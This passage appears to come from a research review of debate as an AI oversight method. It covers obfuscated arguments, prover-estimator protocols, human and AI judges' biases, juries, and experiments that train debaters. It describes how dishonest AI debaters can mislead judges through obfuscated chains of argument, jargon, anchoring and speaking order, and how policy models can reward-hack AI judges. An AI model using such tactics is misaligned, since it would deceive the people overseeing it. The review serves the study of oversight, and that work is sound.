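These numbers are too small to compare the two methods, and the group did not count them as a negative result for debate. They concluded that the experiment was invalid because the models were poor liars. In one example, the program counted sentences beginning with "I", and the input was "Hello world". The consultant defending the wrong answer, 1, claimed that the input met the condition through an "abstract logic" in the program. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the correct side. With harder programs it lied more readily, but the honest debaters also made mistakes.

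Judges who know nothing about programming should be easy to deceive, because a competent liar could invent a false but consistent account of what a Python command does, and only an outside source would expose it. The judges rarely looked for one. In the first pilot, some of them worked through the program themselves, which suggests that the gap in ability was narrower than the group had intended.

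Science questions can widen the gap in ability. Bowman's group had written GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that are meant to be "Google-proof", so that a web search does not give away the answer. These are the difficult science questions in Kenton and colleagues' study. A judge without the right training can read the whole question, look up every term in it and still not know the answer. A single quotation can settle a question about a story, but here she would also have to understand why the quotation supports the answer. Experts can still supply an answer key, which makes the set suitable for sandwiching.

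Kenton and colleagues' two versions of GPQA differ only in whether the debaters can quote from the expert's explanation, so comparing the versions separates an access gap from an ability gap unusually well. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation makes the questions much simpler. In 2024 the questions were also hard for the debaters. Elasky and colleagues now list graduate-level science among the things models do well, so a lack of able debaters is no longer the obstacle, and an untrained person could serve as the judge.

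### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Besides the judge's weakness, the debaters' own limited ability creates a problem, which appeared when people debated physics questions. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described experiments in which human debaters argued before human judges about, for example, a ball on a string or floating icebergs. Barnes and Christiano had found several ways for the dishonest side to win and had changed the rules to stop them. Because some debaters avoided precise answers, the new rules required explicit claims. To stop debaters from changing the meaning of an ambiguous word partway through, the rules for AI debaters let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate, which has not seen the arguments made since.

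One dishonest strategy still worked after all these changes. The debater picks a smaller claim that would probably be true if her answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the claim is true and that it supports her answer, then does the same for the next claim. If her answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about 1 in 1,000. At least one is almost certainly false, but neither she nor her opponent knows which. Barnes and Christiano call the result an obfuscated argument, and they could construct one for every physics question they had been studying.

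Some arithmetic shows why this defeats the judge. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, of which exactly one is false, and the judge has time to check ten. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't say where the mistake is, so the judge picks her ten steps at random. Her chance of finding the false one is

10 ÷ 1,000 = 1 per cent

For a 90 per cent chance, she would have to check 900 steps.

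Finding no mistake tells her almost nothing. A sound argument passes ten checks every time, and the flawed one passes 99 per cent of the time. If she began at 50–50, the probability that the argument is sound rises only to

1 ÷ (1 + 0.99) ≈ 50.3 per cent

The judge can't reject all such arguments either. When an honest debater presents a sound argument of 1,000 steps, a dishonest opponent can say that there must be a mistake somewhere but that he can't find it. The judge then hears the same two speeches as when the argument is flawed and an honest opponent can't find the mistake. Checking ten steps is much more useful when an argument fails only if many of its steps are false. If 100 of the 1,000 steps had to be false for the argument to fail, ten checks of a failed argument would find at least one false step about 65 per cent of the time.

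An ability gap makes the task harder for the honest debater as well as the judge, because experts often know things for reasons they can't break into steps a layperson could follow. A physicist may see at once that the ball slows down, using concepts she has learned to trust over years. To convince a judge who lacks those concepts, she has to build a long argument from simpler ones, and her expertise may not help her find a mistake in an argument of that form. Barnes and Christiano think that experts can justifiably be 90 per cent confident of a claim far more often than they can prove it to a layperson.

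### What the 2018 theorem assumed

Irving and colleagues' theorem about PSPACE seems to rule this out. In their prime-counting example, Bob always names the half of the range where Alice's count is wrong. The theorem assumes he plays perfectly, but the range is far too large for anyone to count, so perfect play here would take unlimited computing power. A real Bob might know from a general formula that the total is wrong without knowing which half contains the error.

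Barnes and Christiano illustrate the difference with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it is a product of smaller primes, but finding those primes is extremely hard. A dishonest debater who claims that it has no smaller prime factors can pick a number X and say that there are none below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is hard and that an opponent's failure to name the factors proves nothing. They think the physics arguments are harder to tell from honest ones.

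They conclude that with realistic debaters, a judge can trust only what the debaters could verify with their own computing power. Debate between polynomial-time debaters reaches only the complexity class MA, not PSPACE. MA resembles NP, except that the checker may use random numbers and make occasional mistakes. On this view, debate still saves the judge work, but it no longer extends to problems beyond the debaters' own reach.

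Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, accepted this limit and asked what debate could still do. They note that in the original version, the honest debater might have to search through every possible solution to win. In their version, if solving a problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs only about T log T steps to win, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however large T is.

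The drawback is that the debater has to write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. For the argument with 1,000 steps, both debaters go through all of them, the opponent names the false one, and the judge checks only that step. The debater then can't hide a mistake, but also can't use an expert's intuition as support until someone has spelled it out in full.

They also give a reason for having two debaters. For questions with a precise mathematical definition, a single prover can convince a sceptical checker of anything in PSPACE. That result fails once the answer depends on human judgements that nobody can reduce to a formula, but competition between provers makes efficient checking possible again.

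### Prover-estimator debate

A newer protocol tries to defeat obfuscated arguments without making anyone write out the whole argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, has to justify a claim. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely he thinks each part of her argument is to be true. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, set out a simplified version:

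1. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims that support it.
2. Bob gives a probability for each of them.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or right.
4. That claim becomes the new subject, and Alice breaks it down in turn.
5. In each round, the judge decides whether Bob's new figures fit the figure he gave earlier for the claim they support. If they don't fit, and Alice predicted the direction of the error, she gains points. If she predicted wrongly, she loses them.
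6. In the last round, the claim is simple enough for the judge to decide directly, and Alice gains or loses points according to whether she was right about Bob's figure.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes in each round are r times those in the round before, where r is more than 2. If r is 3, the first four rounds are worth 3, 9, 27 and 81 points. The fourth is worth more than the other three together, so a debater cannot keep an early lead won by lying once the lie is exposed.

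Suppose Alice is honest and has written a program that works, and Bob says it probably doesn't. She supports her claim with a set of tests. If Bob admits that the tests would probably pass, his estimates are inconsistent and Alice gains points at once. If he insists that a particular test would fail, she picks that test and they continue. Sooner or later he must either contradict himself or deny something the judge can see is true.

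Suppose the program is full of mistakes that neither Alice nor Bob can find. Under the older rules, Bob had to find one. Now he can give each part a probability of being wrong, and Alice has to show where his probabilities are off. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, using not much more computation than Alice, can choose probabilities that she can't distinguish from the truth. Her guesses about his errors are then no better than chance, and on average she gains nothing by lying. The proof assumes that Alice fixes her strategy first and Bob adapts to it, so training would have to approximate that order.

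This protection requires honest provers to make stable arguments, in which small changes in the probabilities of the parts do not have a large effect on the conclusion. Suppose three independent pieces of evidence each have a 90 per cent chance of being sound, and any two of them would be enough. The conclusion is then about 97 per cent likely. If an argument instead has ten steps, each 90 per cent likely and all of them necessary, its conclusion is only 35 per cent likely.

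The 1,000-step argument is an extreme case of such a chain. Bob can rate every step at 99.9 per cent and still reject the conclusion. The protocol cannot tell a sound version from a flawed one, so it rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see this as an error on the safe side. An honest prover needs only one stable argument, and they prove that one exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. But nobody knows how often there is enough such evidence, or whether a judge can tell that it is independent.

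The July 2026 version also corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. The new definition limits the effect of changes in each part's probability considered by itself, whereas the old one used the part's probability given the other parts.

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's account, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it solved her original examples. The difficulty had always been to accept honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones, and a protocol that rejects both does not resolve it. She also observed that the stability condition excludes any proof that needs every step to be correct. The long proof that Irving and colleagues began with is one of these. Irving agreed that the paper should not much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are.

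Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the protocol needs Bob to know whatever Alice knows, which is plausible for two copies of one model but not if Alice is the stronger system. Even if they are copies, Bob may need to see Alice's reasoning to be sure she isn't hiding anything.

### What carries over from one gap to the other

When the judge lacks ability rather than access, debate still beats an adviser who must defend the wrong answer half the time, but its advantage over the judge's own unaided answer is much less secure. If Elasky and colleagues are right, that second advantage depends on a critic who knows better than the judge and a judge who checks what the critic says. Tasks with a hidden text meet both conditions almost automatically, because anyone who has read a story knows more about it than someone who hasn't,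 and software checks the quotations. A judge's success with stories is therefore no evidence that either condition would hold for the reader of the long proof.

Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters make judges more accurate, but this carries over only weakly to judges who lack ability rather than access. Kenton and colleagues saw the same trend when a text was hidden from the judge. When nothing was hidden, stronger debaters were barely more persuasive and the judge's accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because the judge relied less on them for information. Every debater they tested still had an advantage when defending the right answer. Neither Kenton and colleagues nor Elasky and colleagues trained their debaters to win, whereas Google DeepMind researchers did in 2026.

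A wider gap in ability probably makes oversight harder whatever the method. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels, Baek, Kantamneni and Tegmark, who measured how often a weaker system could successfully oversee a stronger one in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in strength, but in every game the rate fell as the stronger system improved.

The experiments with stories provide no evidence about obfuscated arguments, because either debater can search the whole of a short story and expose a false claim. Irving wrote in 2025 that most oversight experiments since 2018 had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes wants fewer, deeper experiments with well-trained judges, and would count one as a success only if the judges were right almost every time. Beating a baseline by a statistically significant margin would not be enough.

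Jacob Pfau, who helped write the safety case sketch for debate, suggested a task that might reveal the problem. The debaters see a textbook proof that is hidden from the judge, who has to decide whether it uses a particular theorem. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also valid, so checking the steps won't expose him. The honest debater has to explain why a mathematician would have found the textbook's proof more natural.

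## Judges with prior beliefs and biases

Fiction is convenient for testing debate because judges have no firm views about, say, an alien ship in a story they haven't read. But a real overseer who must decide whether a drug is safe, or whether an AI system's research plan is sound, may already believe something false about it. The third premise in the argument for the test bed is that a study's judges err as real overseers would. Testing that premise requires judges who have prior beliefs about the questions they decide.

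In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell argue that such beliefs could decide whether debate works at all, because debate acts as an amplifier. If a judge gives up a bias once someone points it out, an honest debater can win by doing so, and debaters trained on her verdicts will learn to correct her. If she would rather hear her bias confirmed, the same training will teach them to confirm it, and she will end up further from the truth than she began. For this reason, they guess that debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability.

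Irving and Askell call the threshold an intuition that could fail. The range between clear success and clear failure might be very wide, or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. If it varies, a judge's success on one subject is weak evidence of how well that judge will do on another.

### Sceptics and believers on COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited judges who disagreed about COVID-19. From a pool of 650 people, they selected 34 who held the mainstream scientific view and 34 who were sceptical of it. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. An example of this kind of claim is that home-made cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks.

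Judges first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then spent three rounds with either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or one copy arguing a randomly assigned side. The models had relevant scientific sources to cite, and the judges could ask questions. Afterward, the judges answered again. After quality checks, 448 sessions of each type remained.

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
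|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream judges and sceptics by about 7 percentage points. Rahman and colleagues also report that final accuracy was higher after debate than after consultancy, by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. These differences are easy to mistake for gains from debate. The sceptics' difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2), and about half of the mainstream judges' difference comes from how badly they did with a consultant.

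Mainstream judges seem to have trusted the consultant too much. When they began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, they kept it only 40 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for sceptics. A general distrust of official-sounding advice may have protected the sceptics from a single dishonest adviser. In debate, the opponent gave mainstream judges similar protection.

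The two groups were almost equally accurate before they heard any arguments. Sceptics' general views of the pandemic evidently did little to push them towards wrong answers on these claims, so the experiment was an easier test of debate than the choice of judges suggests. The results for judges who began with a wrong answer are more informative. Debate corrected 62 per cent of wrong answers held with low confidence, but only 33 per cent of those held with more than 70 per cent confidence. Consultancy corrected 42 per cent of the confident mistakes, though the difference from debate could be due to chance. For confident judges, the clearer benefit of debate was that fewer gave up a right answer, 13 per cent after a debate compared with 27 per cent after a consultancy.

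Rahman and colleagues also measured how well judges' confidence matched their accuracy, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, where they heard from a lone adviser. They were much better calibrated after debates than after consultancies, but only slightly better than if they had always said 50 per cent.

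### Beliefs that point to the wrong answer

Carro and colleagues made the judge's belief matter more. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about and wrote a true and a false general statement for each. They also wrote ten pairs of more specific statements per subject, so that anyone who accepted the false general statement would tend to accept the false specific ones too.

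One general question was whether anyone has built an aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The specific question was what the United States did about supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true answer is that it banned such flights, restricting an existing market, while the false answer is that it paid for exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable. In the debate, the honest side cited Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner. The other side replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who already doubted that supersonic airliners had existed might well have accepted this reply, and the experiment did not allow judges to look anything up.

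Participants stated a general belief, answered the specific question, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. Some questioned a single consultant instead of reading a debate. Others read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject, which tested whether a correction would spread to related beliefs. Other groups discussed the debate with fellow judges. The study analysed judgments from 507 people.

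| Condition | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Of these, with the true general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Of these, with the false general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The judges' starting accuracy was 41.3 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers had balanced the sample so that about half of the judges held the false general belief, which led those judges to the false specific answer four times in five and lowered the average.

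Accuracy rose significantly after debate (p = 0.028) and did not rise after consultancy. This does not establish that the two methods differ, and Carro and colleagues report no direct test of the difference for human judges. Their percentages correspond to 53 correct answers out of 92 after debate and 39 out of 80 after consultancy. If the methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance roughly 3 times in 10. Comparing the gains in accuracy favours debate more, with a difference of 19 points (p of about 0.03 before correcting for the study's many other comparisons). But the debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. It started lower partly because 49 per cent of its members held the false general belief, compared with 40 per cent of the consultancy group.

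A result of 53 out of 92 is also not clearly better than guessing, since 92 coin tosses would produce at least that many heads about 9 times in 100. The gain was therefore mostly a matter of bringing misinformed people back to roughly even odds of being right. Among the 45 judges with the false general belief, 13 changed from the wrong answer to the right one and 2 changed the other way, but 25 were still wrong. The change within this group was not significant after correction.

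Even so, debate moved these judges in the right direction, as one would expect if people give up a bias when someone points it out. They may have found this easier because they held their beliefs weakly. Carro and colleagues deliberately chose subjects on which people have weak opinions, and the judges' confidence before the debate averaged only 58 out of 100. Less confident judges gained about 4 points more than confident ones, which could be due to chance but is consistent with the direction of the COVID-19 results. The debaters also had no information about what the judge believed, whereas an AI system with that information could choose its arguments to suit the judge.

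Judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 after a consultancy, although they were no more accurate. It rose less after a debate, from 58 to 68.

The answer key is a weakness of the study. The researchers wrote the statements themselves from sources such as NASA, and no specialists checked them. One of the general statements labeled true is that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs. Whether this is true depends on what counts as an organ, so a well-informed judge could have marked it false.

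### Rhetoric that moves verdicts

In these studies, the judges' mistaken beliefs were about the subject of the debate. People also have biases that apply to any subject, such as mistaking length for thoroughness. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a debater could win by exploiting these biases.

The experiment used four short detective puzzles with known solutions. One AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original puzzle had most often blamed. Both debaters had the whole story, which the judge had not read. They could interpret its facts but not invent new ones. Each debater presented the facts that favoured its side, argued its case, and then replied to the other.

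Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's arguments and replies, leaving the other side's words unchanged. In some versions, the rewritten side kept returning to facts from its opening speech to anchor the judge's impression. In others, it made its arguments longer and added a reason, used technical-sounding language, or relied on fallacies such as the false dilemma. They made these versions for both the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing the innocent suspect, to separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right. Including the four originals, there were 68 debates.

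After exclusions, 369 people had each judged one debate, and they got a 50-cent bonus for naming the culprit. On average, the manipulations moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A debater who would otherwise have won half the time would have won about 59 per cent of the time by using them. All four types of manipulation had effects in the same direction, between 7.1 and 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. The planned sample was only about 80 people per type, too few to detect an effect of this size reliably.

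Liu and colleagues screened the manipulated debates before showing them to anyone, so the average effect of jargon or long speeches is probably smaller than 8.6 points. Six AI models judged each debate. The researchers kept it only if at least one model switched its verdict to the manipulated side and none switched away, and otherwise generated a new version. But 8.6 points may be an underestimate for a debater trained to win, which would also keep the tactics that worked and would select them over many more attempts, perhaps by testing them on the person it had to persuade.

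Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41 per cent when the accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as evidence that judges prefer the first speaker. But the same side spoke first in every version of a given puzzle, so the two figures come from different pairs of puzzles, and the first pair may have been easier.

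Together, the two figures mean that judges found the culprit only about half the time. In the science fiction experiments, an honest debater could often quote a line that nearly settled the question, but in the detective puzzles both sides worked from the same true facts and the judge had to decide which interpretation was better. People did no better than chance at this, even though an opponent could reply to every argument.

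After giving their verdicts, the participants tried to identify which side had used manipulative rhetoric. The 88 who identified it correctly had sided with it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. Recognising manipulation may help people resist it, but people may also have been more willing to call a side manipulative if they had just decided against it.

### Whether AI models can stand in for human judges

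Training a debater may take many thousands of verdicts, more than people can easily supply, so AI models are likely to do much of the judging. Researchers also use AI judges because these are cheap. Carro and colleagues analysed more than 75,000 verdicts from AI models, about 150 for every verdict from a person. Results from AI judges apply to people only if AI models and people make similar mistakes.

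In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that people judged more accurately than AI models in every type of session they tried. But a year later, Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges without special instructions were right 69.8 per cent of the time after a debate, almost the same as people (70.1 per cent). When the researchers told the models to adopt the background and COVID-19 beliefs of particular kinds of people, accuracy rose to 78.5 per cent. The researchers take this as a sign that such judges could help supervise advanced AI. But a model that imitates a sceptic and judges more accurately than real sceptics has not reproduced their errors, so it is a poor guide to how debate would affect them.

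Carro and colleagues gave their debates to eight AI models, and the results depended heavily on the model:

| AI judge, with no assigned belief | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
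| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. All the models started well ahead of the human judges, probably because their training data included the relevant facts. A debate could therefore give them little new information, but it could still lead them to change correct answers to wrong ones.

To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers also tested models that they had instructed to believe the false general statement. Before debate, the five commercial models (Gemini, GPT and Claude) were between 4 and 18 per cent accurate. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent and GPT-4o from 17.7 to 26.8, but lowered GPT-5.2 from 16.7 to 5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 13.1 to 8.1. People with the same false beliefs had improved from 20 to 44 per cent. The researchers told the models to answer from the assigned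 point of view but to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, so a model that kept its view may only have been playing its assigned role.

The three small models also favoured whichever side spoke first. Carro and colleagues presented every debate in both orders, so this result avoids the problem with the detective puzzles. Llama was right 83 per cent of the time when the honest side spoke first and 42 per cent when it spoke second. Debate appeared to lower Llama's accuracy only because of the debates in which the honest side spoke second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear preference. An experiment with a small AI judge and a fixed speaking order could therefore make debate look very good or very bad for a reason unrelated to the arguments.

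The AI results also leave the threshold idea unsettled. The three small models lost accuracy after debates, and in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments the weakest judge did worse with a debate when nothing was hidden from it. Both results fit the idea that debate misleads poor judges. Yet in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an extra round of debate helped a deliberately weakened AI judge more than a standard one, making it almost as accurate as the standard judge was without the extra round. Among people, the weaker maths students in Boudreau and McCubbins's experiment gained about as much from opposing experts as the stronger ones did. If there is a threshold, general ability does not seem to determine whether a judge is above it.

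### Training judges

Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could find or train "superjudges", by analogy with superforecasters. Research on forecasting gave them some grounds for this. A brief course in probability improved people's forecasts for a year or two afterwards, and the best forecasters stayed accurate for years and did better still in teams. Irving and Askell left open whether skill at judging debates carries over from one subject to another. This is crucial because judges can only practise on questions with known answers and must then judge debates about questions without them.

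The New York University experiment is the closest thing to a trial of judge training. Its judges still made some confident mistakes after months of practice with feedback. Nobody can say how much the practice helped, because no untrained judges saw the same debates.

Judges can also learn what to look for. Irving and Askell expected a good judge to check whether an argument is consistent with itself and with the facts she can verify, which takes less expertise than producing the argument. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist that covers the evidence for each claim, the logic and the replies to objections. They note that similar aids have made courtroom judges' decisions more alike. More similar decisions need not be more accurate, though, and no one has tested the checklist on debates. In Liu and colleagues' study, participants who explained their verdict by physical evidence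 were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the others. But some puzzles may have had clearer physical evidence, which would have made participants more likely both to cite it and to reach the right verdict. Noticing an inconsistency also takes some ability. In Kenton and colleagues' logic puzzles, AI judges often failed to use a flaw that a debater had pointed out.

A less demanding approach is to act only on verdicts the judge is sure of. When Carro and colleagues discarded the judgments of people who were less than 85 per cent confident after a debate, accuracy rose from 61 to 75 per cent, but only 28 per cent of the judgments were left. This approach would fail with a judge whose confidence comes from a mistaken belief. AI judges assigned a false belief were more confident when wrong than when right.

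### Juries

If one judge is unreliable, several might do better. Condorcet's jury theorem, a result from the eighteenth century, states when this is true. If three judges are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.6, a majority of three judges is right 65 per cent of the time and a majority of seven 71 per cent. For p = 0.4, those figures fall to 35 and 29 per cent. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (2022), a study of committees whose members can themselves be reviewed, describes the theorem as resting on a knife's edge. If the judges are even slightly worse than chance, adding more of them eventually makes the majority almost certain to be wrong. Juries would thus have a threshold at exactly 50 per cent, like the one Irving and Askell suspected in debate.

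*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) makes a theoretical case for juries. As Carro and colleagues summarise it, a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and a jury whose members have different weaknesses may reduce that risk. But if the members share a bias, a majority vote preserves it however large the jury is.

The theorem also shows how a debater might mislead a jury. Jargon that fools 40 per cent of people will fool a majority of a seven-judge jury only 29 per cent of the time, but jargon that fools 60 per cent of people will fool a majority 71 per cent of the time. Training against juries would therefore reward debaters for finding the biases that most people share.

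Carro and colleagues tested voting after their experiment by sorting 216 of the human judges into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, then counting their votes. A simple majority was right in 43.1 per cent of groups before the debate and 62.5 per cent afterwards. When confident judges' votes were given more weight, the figures were 45.8 and 65.3 per cent, the highest final accuracy of any method they tried with people. Both increases are significant (p = 0.028), but the test compares groups before and after a debate, not groups with single judges. In the three conditions that supplied the groups, individuals were right about 59 per cent of the time after the debate. Three independent judges of that accuracy would reach about 63 per cent by majority vote, so simple voting performed roughly as the theorem predicts. Weighting the votes corrected only two more of the 72 groups, which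 could easily be due to chance.

Shared beliefs limited how accurate voting could be. In half of the groups, most members held the false general belief. Weighting the votes raised these groups' accuracy from 19 to 44 per cent, while the other groups reached 86 per cent.

Real juries also talk before they vote, but discussion did not help the judges here. Among judges who discussed the debate in small groups for up to ten minutes, accuracy was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it, while confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among people who discussed a debate with two AI judges, accuracy rose from 54 to 57 per cent, which was not a significant change.

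Discussion sometimes made judges less accurate when they were all copies of one AI model. Carro and colleagues had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss each debate until they agreed, and their accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent. Judges in the minority tended to give way whether or not they were right. In panels of seven drawn from several models, discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent, which supports the argument for diversity. But the researchers had also given these judges different demographic backgrounds to imitate, so the mixture of models may not explain the improvement.

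Different models can still make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small language models could decide whether an answer was correct, without a debate. The best jury of three was right 89.61 per cent of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model, because the strongest models mostly made the same mistakes. Picking jurors whose errors differ might have helped more, but an overseer without an answer key cannot know which questions each juror gets wrong.

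## Debaters trained to win

Debate is meant as a training method, but in most experiments so far the debaters were people or AI models told to argue for one side. The fourth premise in the case for the test bed is that these debaters argue as AI trained to win would. A model that is only given instructions argues much as it already tends to, but training can make a rare tactic common if it wins debates, even a tactic nobody would have thought to request.

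Suppose a model uses a misleading tactic in one argument out of 1,000, and the tactic wins 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the model's other arguments. In an experiment with 400 arguments, the tactic would probably never appear. Now suppose that each round of training makes every kind of argument more common in proportion to how often it wins. The odds that the model uses the tactic then grow by a factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8, each round. After 12 rounds they are

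(1 ÷ 999) × 1.8¹² ≈ 1.16

so the model uses the tactic more often than not.

Training debaters to win also rewards an honest debater for finding better ways to expose a lie. Which effect is larger depends on the judge. Experiments with models that were instructed to debate, rather than trained to win, don't reliably show which is larger, because some of those models conceded or refused when they had to defend a wrong answer.

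### Whether people can still stand in for AI

People first stood in for AI debaters because they argued much better than AI models did. That is no longer true, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Both held text conversations with members of the public and tried to persuade them of a position on British policy. The debaters picked the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000.

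People rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and the AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Those 43 improved by about one point, which could be due to chance.

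The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers made it reply as slowly and briefly as the coached debaters. It normally replied in under a second with about 294 words. When it had to take a minute and a half and write about 55 words, it was as persuasive as the debaters. Its advantage seems to have come from the number of factual claims it could fit into a conversation, about 37 at full speed and 12 when slowed. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell when a partner was making false claims.

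This makes people worse stand-ins for AI debaters than they were in Michael and colleagues' 2023 experiment. Judges who resist a dishonest student may not resist a dishonest AI model that can produce three times as many claims. But that experiment's limit of roughly 125 words a turn would remove much of an AI model's advantage in volume. Under a similar limit, skilled people may still be a fair substitute for AI models not trained to debate.

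The comparison is weaker evidence about AI trained to debate. Hackenburg and colleagues' models were following a prompt, and training them on the same audience's reactions might have widened the gap. Their conversations also had no opponent, so they resemble consultancy more than debate. An equally fast opponent could challenge the false claims, but the judge would then have twice as much to read.

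### The first training experiments

Researchers first trained debaters on questions about stories that the judge could not see. In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan at Anthropic trained versions of Claude 2 to argue for assigned answers to QuALITY questions. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's, because earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents. A debater received a larger reward the more strongly the judge favoured its answer over the alternative.

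Radhakrishnan also trained the judge, using the answer key. The judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1 to 77.7 per cent, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67 per cent even with more training. These figures combine debaters of every strength, so the improvement came from training the judge. The debaters became more convincing, but stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate.

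Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did find that effect in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate against copies of itself. At each turn the model wrote two versions of its speech, and they played out the rest of the debate from each. They then trained the model, without an answer key, to prefer whichever version had left the judge more confident in the model's side. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had first trained on human verdicts from earlier studies, partly because the original model agreed with a lone consultant 72 per cent of the time.

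Judges were 4 percentage points more accurate after the debaters had this training. Similar training also made consultants more convincing, but it did not make the judge more accurate. The debaters had learned to quote almost twice as much of the story, whereas the consultants seemed to quote less and mostly repeated themselves. With a different judge, the debaters' ranking stayed nearly the same, while the consultants' ranking changed a lot. This suggests that the consultants had learned what appealed to one particular judge.

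Letting debaters reply to each other added little to judges' accuracy. Across training, judges were right 77 per cent of the time with debate, 75 per cent with double consultancy, in which the two advisers do not reply to each other, and 68 per cent with ordinary consultancy. Judges were also as accurate after debates with no replies as after debates with one round of replies. Most of the benefit therefore came from seeing the best evidence for both sides, as in the earlier experiments with stories.

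### Training a model to solve problems

Both of these experiments assigned the answers and relied on an access gap. Google DeepMind researchers dropped both features in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking means getting more reward without doing the task better, here by exploiting the judge. The researchers trained a model on maths problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition, and let the judge see everything except the debaters' private reasoning.

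Each contest has five steps:

1. The generator, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads a problem, reasons in private, and writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic, a copy of the same model, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
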